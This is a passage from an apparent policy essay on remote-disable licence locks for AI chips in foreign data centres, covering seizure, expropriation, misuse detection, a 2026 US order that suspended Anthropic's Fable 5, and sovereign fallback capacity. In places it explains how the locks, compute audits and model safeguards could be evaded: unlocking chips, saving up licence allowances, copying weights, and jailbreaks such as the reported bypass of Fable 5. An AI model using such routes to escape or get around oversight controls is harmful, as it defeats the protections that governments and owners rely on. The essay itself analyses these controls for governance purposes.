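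The host could, however, download an open-weight model and use the seized chips for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. That stage can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, did almost equally well at the end of the first stage. On Anthropic's own index of general ability, the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140. A host with a good starting model could therefore gain more from a week of seized compute than the table suggests.

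The owner can reduce the compute a host would gain from a seizure without shortening the licences. If the chips' week-long licences expired at different times, spread evenly over the week, the seized chips would have half a week left on average. The host would get half as much compute as it would from a full week of use, and the number of working chips would start to fall at once. If the licences counted operations instead of days, the owner would also need to cap the balance on each chip. Otherwise a host planning a seizure could leave the chips idle for a month and save up their allowances.

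After the licences lapse, the lock's protection depends on how many chips the host can unlock. If its engineers unlocked one chip in a hundred, the 1,000 working chips would need 116 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If they found a method that worked on every chip, the licences would only have delayed the host's use of the compute.

Even a complete failure of the lock would matter less each year, because the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 Belfield cited a projection that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 63 years to complete it.

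### Seizing a running site

A host that wants a working data centre will keep the power and cooling on and try to keep the staff. The operating licence is the most useful lock against such a host. Encryption protects only the weights, and location checks don't help because the chips have not moved.

AI chips do not yet have such licences, so an owner today would have to shut down the servers remotely before the host state cut their network connection.

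Chipmaking already has something similar to a remote switch. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable the machines it had sold to TSMC in Taiwan if China invaded. Nobody has had to test this, and an army that had isolated the factory might be able to prevent the shutdown.

### Taking the chips elsewhere

A retreating army or a failing government might carry the chips away instead. Moving all of them would be hard, because a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. But they could take only some of the chips, and the smuggling through Malaysia shows that there would be buyers for stolen ones.

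Both an expiring licence and a location check would help in this case, because the chips would be cut off from the key holder and far from their approved site. In a similar case, CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it travelled as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that the dealer had locked it remotely. CNN's source said they were looking for experts to get around the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

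Thieves could do the same with chips, and could spend years working on them in a laboratory. Aarne and Petrie list this among the main dangers to their sealed devices, along with secret tampering inside a known data centre and sabotage at the factory. They point out that breaking rules on AI development would require compromising many devices. A laboratory that opens chips one at a time would take a long time to assemble a useful cluster.

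### Copying the weights

A licence on the chips does not protect the weights, because the host could run a copied model on unlocked chips anywhere. The only technical protection is to keep unencrypted weights inside the protected part of the hardware at all times, or not to send the weights abroad.

Someone could also copy the weights long before any open dispute, and the owner might never notice. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. A host state with its own intelligence service and legal power over the building's staff is a much stronger opponent than either.

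Once the weights have been stolen, the owner cannot disable them or make them unusable by withholding spare parts. It can try to punish the host, and it can train a better model. An owner that doubts its host should therefore care more about which models it sends than about the lock on the chips. It could run older or weaker models at a risky site and keep the newest at home.

### Lawful orders and expropriation

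A host state may not need force to take control of the compute. It could pass a law transferring the data centre to a state company, or a court could order the operator to give a ministry priority on the chips. International investment treaties generally allow a state to take foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. An arbitration tribunal might later award the owner money, but the chips would stay in the host state.

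Keeping the licence key abroad helps in one respect, since local employees cannot hand over a key they do not have. But the host can order the company itself to renew the licences. If the company refuses, it may be breaking local law, and the host can act against its staff, bank accounts and other contracts in the country. If it complies, the host gets the compute without having to break the lock. The company's home government could meanwhile order it not to renew, leaving it with two conflicting lawful orders, a problem the lock does not solve.

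Iran's nationalisation of British-owned oil in 1951 shows how much an owner can do about a seizure without a lock. The British technicians left, an international boycott cut exports to almost nothing, and the refinery at Abadan stood nearly idle until a new government made a deal in 1954. A boycott would do less harm to a government that seized a data centre, because it could use the computing power at home, while Iran needed foreign buyers for its oil.

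### Pressure after a lock fails

Spare parts give an owner some lasting influence over a seized site. Chips, power equipment and cooling pumps fail, and the host state would have to buy replacements from a few foreign suppliers. This pressure works slowly. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which Washington stopped supplying parts. Iran stripped some of the aircraft to repair others, bought parts on the black market and kept part of the fleet flying for four decades. A data centre has even more identical units to strip, but repaired or not, its chips would be far behind the newest after four years.

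Sanctions on new chips would therefore probably hurt more than a ban on spare parts. A host that seized one generation of chips and received no more would fall behind as fast as the industry advanced. The threat works best on a host that expects to need more chips, and would do little to deter a faction fighting for survival or an invader that never expected to buy any.

The owner's government could also destroy the site by cyberattack or bombing. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival powers would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. A large data centre is an easy target because its location is known and it cannot move. But bombing a site in a friendly country would be an act of war, and the threat is credible only when the stakes are extreme.

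### Misuse without a seizure

A permissive action link only needs to block arming until the code is entered, whatever the bomb's intended use, because every use without the president's permission is forbidden. AI chips are authorized to run every day, and most of the thousands of jobs they run are harmless. A lock that stopped misuse would have to tell the harmful jobs from the rest.

Misuse is very hard to detect from inside a chip, because training a model to find tumours and training one to write malicious software involve the same multiplications, on different data and for a different purpose. Aarne and Petrie say only that hardware enforcement could block "some forms" of malicious use.

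A chip can measure how much computation a job uses, count the chips working on it and check whether the software is on an approved list. With such a list, a lock only has to check which software is running, not what it is being used for. This works for a chatbot whose safeguards the owner trusts. But customers could no longer run new software without permission, and people can misuse an approved model too. Scher and colleagues note that it is relatively easy to find inputs that get current models past their developers' restrictions.

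Limits on quantity also miss much of the danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If an hour on one chip cost $2, that money would buy 500 hours, which a site with 100,000 chips uses in 18 seconds.

Misuse is also rare, so most of the jobs a detector flags could be harmless. If a site ran 10,000 jobs a day and one was forbidden, a detector that judged 95 per cent of jobs correctly would probably catch it, but would also flag about 500 harmless ones. Someone would have to investigate all of them, using data that many customers would refuse to share.

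Most recent proposals rely on a company's records, rather than the chip, to show what compute is used for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute goes to research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the user, model, data and chip-hours of every job.

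Dean and Larsen concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. On a site with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent of a year's computation is 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The method might show that a company had slowed its research overall, but it could miss one dangerous project.

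These records would be less reliable on foreign soil, where the people who keep them are subject to the host's police. Belfield mentions a check that relies less on such records, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is doing.

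Confidential computing makes misuse harder to detect, because it hides a host ministry's work from the owner as well. The owner and the host would have to agree in advance on what the owner may see, and a host with something to hide would try to keep that to a minimum.

Model developers are better placed to judge purpose, because they can see who is using a model and what for. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to organisations it trusted, and it monitors how the model uses outside tools. Such controls cover only the developer's own models, and only while those models run under its control. They don't apply to a host that rents bare chips and installs its own model.

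Once somebody discovers the misuse, the owner can still refuse to renew the licence. The delay before discovery therefore matters more than the length of the licence. If inspectors took a month to notice that a host was using 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run, the site would already have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, even on hourly licences.

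## What stops the key holder from abusing the lock?

Very little stops a key holder today. No treaty obliges the United States to keep American chips or models working for an ally. In June 2026 a single letter from the US government led an American company to switch off two of the world's most capable AI models.

A chip can detect that its operating licence has expired, but not why. A host that accepts the lock therefore has to trust the key holder's motives as well as its engineering.

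### What a refusal costs

A US president's private decision never to release the bombs at Büchel would matter only in a war, or sooner if an enemy learned of it and felt safer. But if an owner stopped renewing daily licences at a data centre abroad, doctors in the host state could by the next morning lose the software that helps them read scans.

A shorter licence gives a thief less computing time, but it also gives the host less time to settle a dispute with the owner or move its work elsewhere. Moving is slow because the host would need free chips in another data centre, copies of its data, and models it could run without the owner's help.

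### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

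Anthropic received the order on 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

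Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack Fable 5 had demonstrated. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

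Users did not all get their access back at the same time.

| User | On 12 June 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Some early testers of a Mythos preview, including Cisco | Kept access | No interruption |
| Selected US organisations using Mythos 5 | Lost access | Returned after US approval on 26 June |
| Fable 5 users worldwide | Lost access | Returned from 1 July |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Lost the access to Mythos 5 that the EU had negotiated | Access came around 10 September |

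Early testers of Anthropic's Mythos were an exception to the US order and kept their access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The European agency waited longest for access (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

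Allied politicians reacted with alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Next Web reported that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, and that hospitals and financial firms found their tools disabled without warning. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, and a cut-off after three years would do far more harm.

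President Macron, who was hosting a G7 summit that week, called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He pleaded with the United States to share its best AI and promised more money for France's own industry in case it did not. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts, including Americans, had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

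Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks the European alarm is overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw, for which export controls were the only available tool. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without making the country's most profitable companies shut off their services.

That reassurance depends on the order having been so broad. It hurt Anthropic's American customers as much as its foreign ones, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. Someone holding the licence keys for a data centre in one country could stop that site alone, with much less harm to the owner's home market, so a more precise lock would be easier to misuse.

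A lock on the chips would also stop every model on the site, whereas in June Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

The episode gives a rough idea of how long a licence would need to last for a host to keep operating through a dispute between allies. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. With weekly licences, a data centre in the same dispute would have stopped by 19 June. Licences of 19 days would have kept it running, but they would also let someone who seized 100,000 H100s just after a renewal perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

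### Rationing models and chips

In the same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI first offered them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did not want such arrangements to become permanent, according to The National (2026). The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying companies need no such permission.

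In practice, it has become hard to share frontier models without the US government's consent. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the companies' lists of trusted partners now require explicit government approval, although officials call participation voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government can preview certain models before any other partner. RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so an ally cannot know in advance which ones it may have to wait for.

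The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access after it lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE is among the places where American companies most want to build, yet its government was still asking for a part in the decision.

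G7 leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing, and his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that he came home without even an informal guarantee.

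The rationing covers chips as well. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, described in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they may not import. But it also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American export licences, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Data centres in those five countries now face a new American check because of what Chinese customers might do there.

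### Backdoors and supplier influence

China raised fears of a hidden switch a year before the Fable 5 order. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claims by American specialists that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

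Nvidia denied having any such power. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a hardware switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found weaknesses in it, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it.

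China published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Even so, the accusation shows a drawback of any lock. Buyers who cannot inspect a chip must trust the seller, which is harder once governments openly discuss remote shutdown. Reber's objection is strongest against a secret switch with a single key holder. An open design with several key holders would answer part of it, though a stolen or forged key could still stop many chips at once.

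In 2026 the US government made a similar argument about one of its own suppliers. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

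The legal fight continues, with Anthropic asking the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Neither court's decision concerns chips or binds a court abroad. But the Pentagon is a powerful customer, and Anthropic is subject to US law. If a supplier's influence is a risk even to the Pentagon, a foreign ministry has more reason to worry about a supplier that must obey another government.

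### Doubts about American release

European governments have faced the nuclear version of this problem since the 1950s, when de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe. Such doubts grew in 2025. That February Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain on whether their nuclear weapons could help protect Germany. In March the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

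Rumours spread that Washington could remotely disable the F-35s it sells to allies, which the F-35 programme office denied. But the aircraft depends on American spare parts and software updates, and *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) noted that Canada and others had become wary of buying it. Most hosts of American bombs are acquiring the F-35A to carry them, so they will need Washington's help to keep the aircraft flying as well as its permission to use the bombs. The aircraft is a closer parallel to hosted compute than the bomb is, because a host needs the supplier's continuing cooperation.

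Macron's March 2026 offer of forward deterrence would give France's neighbours a second protector. They would get no key, because the French president alone would still decide whether to use French weapons. But an enemy would have to consider both the American and French presidents, neither of whom could block the other.

A country hosting AI chips could copy this by dealing with two owners under different governments. That is hard to arrange now because American companies design most of the best chips and China is the main alternative. A European data centre run by a French company with Nvidia chips would still depend on the US government for replacement chips.

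### Spreading or limiting the power to refuse

Letting any one of several major states renew an operating licence would protect a host better than having a second supplier of the same chips. But it would not have brought back Fable 5 in June 2026, because Washington's order applied to a model that Anthropic controlled. The US government could also order an American cloud company to shut down its servers at the site, whatever the chips' licences allowed. The scheme would therefore work best where a local company operates the data centre and runs models it holds itself.

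The fallback guarantee is a minimum of computation that no key holder could withdraw, so a thief would get it too. Suppose 5 per cent of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s could never be stopped. Working together, those 5,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days. If the hardware let them work only in separate groups of 16, each group would need about 20 years.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the limit on connections between chips works, and engineers would have to build that limit in before the sale. Ansari lists new ways of spreading training across separate sites among the main threats to compute controls, so a limit that looks safe today might not stay safe.

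Some proposals rely on promises instead of hardware. Reiners wants Washington to guarantee access to American AI. Frazier proposes agreements under which governments share technology unless they can justify withholding it, and countries that accept more inspection get more advanced capabilities. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, discusses assured access in return for safety commitments, but reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

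The European cybersecurity agency's experience supports that doubt. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 directly with Anthropic, but the company's willingness made no difference once the US government objected. A useful guarantee would have to come from Washington, and later administrations would have to honour it.

### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, suggest that Europe prepare to replace American AI quickly instead of trying to match it. They call this "AI latency", after the nuclear latency of countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to build them fairly fast. A fully independent European technology base would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade, whereas latency would need only a "good enough" model in a crisis.

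They propose that a group of willing countries do five things:

1. run a permanent programme that adapts leading open-weight models;
2. invest in shared computing capacity and high-quality data;
3. train people in every stage of building and running a model;
4. have governments buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers;
5. agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency effort, such as sudden export restrictions.

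The fifth point, Ward-Jackson and McBride's call for an AI equivalent of Article 5, may be the hardest. Article 5 is the NATO clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. An order like that of 12 June would surely qualify as a sudden export restriction, but governments would have disagreed about whether the June order would last. It ended after 19 days, too soon for anyone to have trained a new model from scratch. Only models that engineers had already adapted and tested would help in a short cut-off.

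Open-weight models are a good fallback because nobody can withdraw a file that a host has already downloaded. Many of the best are Chinese, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* relays reports that they can do most of what Fable 5 does. A European ministry that adopted a Chinese model would escape an American cut-off but would have to check the model for hidden flaws, while the EU is trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese technology.

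The fallback also needs chips that no foreign key holder can disable. A host may have few of these even if it has many data centres. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

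Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced chips, and keep their software easy to move between data centres. The chips are affordable. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues gave for small clusters, about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, a reserve of 5,000 would cost roughly $160 million before buildings and power. But the chips would need regular replacement to keep up with new models. Wide adoption of locks would also weaken the reserve, which is the best defence against their abuse. If every new chip needed an operating licence, the reserve would be useless in a cut-off unless the licence permanently allowed a minimum level of use.

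Washington might discourage such reserves too. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling members of Pax Silica that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose aims conflicted with American ones. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. If it did, a European or Japanese scheme to pool chips could count as such an initiative.

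### Power and land

A host can threaten to retaliate, since it controls the site's electricity and land. A 100-megawatt data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month in revenue, according to the Carnegie study, so a host that cut the power could cost the owner more than $6 million a day. Turkey used similar leverage in 1975, when it closed American intelligence sites in response to an arms embargo.

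The host's threat to cut the power has several weaknesses. A power cut would interrupt service to the owner's customers but would not restore it to the host's own hospitals, and it would harm the hospitals too if they used the same building. The loss would also fall mainly on a company, while the company's government might be the one refusing licences. Anthropic did help to get the June order lifted, but that took more than two weeks.

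Using leverage also weakens it. According to the Stanford memo, a country may be able to use its hold over energy or minerals only once before suppliers turn elsewhere. Similarly, a host that cut off a data centre would probably never get another.

Europe, Japan and South Korea have broader leverage, because the American industry needs their chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips. Brookings advises them not to openly threaten to use it, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. This works between economies of similar weight, but it offers little to a small host that contributes only land and electricity.

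### Whether locks concentrate power

A few states make the advanced chips or the machines that produce them. If every chip needed a licence to run, those states could decide who could use the chips, even in countries that had paid for them in full. Export controls mostly affect future sales and could not stop an H20 already running in Shanghai, but a lock could. A lock would also be easier to use quietly, because a government has to issue an order to impose an export control, whereas a key holder can cut off a host by letting the host's licences expire.

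Defenders of locks reply that the United States already has much of this power and uses it with little openness. The government never published its June directive, and by Anthropic's account it gave its evidence verbally. A lock could come with published rules, a record of every signature and a requirement that several states agree. Anthropic objected to the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe AI through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

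How much new power a lock on the chips would create depends on who runs the data centre. Where an American company operates the servers, Washington can already stop the service by ordering the company to do so, and a lock would add little. Where a local company has bought the chips and runs its own models on them, the lock would create a power that no foreign government has today.

Even with a lock, a single key holder could refuse licences as secretly as the Commerce Department sent its letter. Better safeguards would come from rules on using the keys, such as a duty to give written reasons, a notice period and a body to hear appeals. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group where governments would settle disputes over AI export controls. That group could also review refusals, though it would need to meet within days if licences lasted only a short time.

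The United States has little incentive to accept such limits on a power it already has, and it declined to give Viola even an informal promise. A host's best chance to demand them is before construction starts, while the owner still needs its land and electricity.
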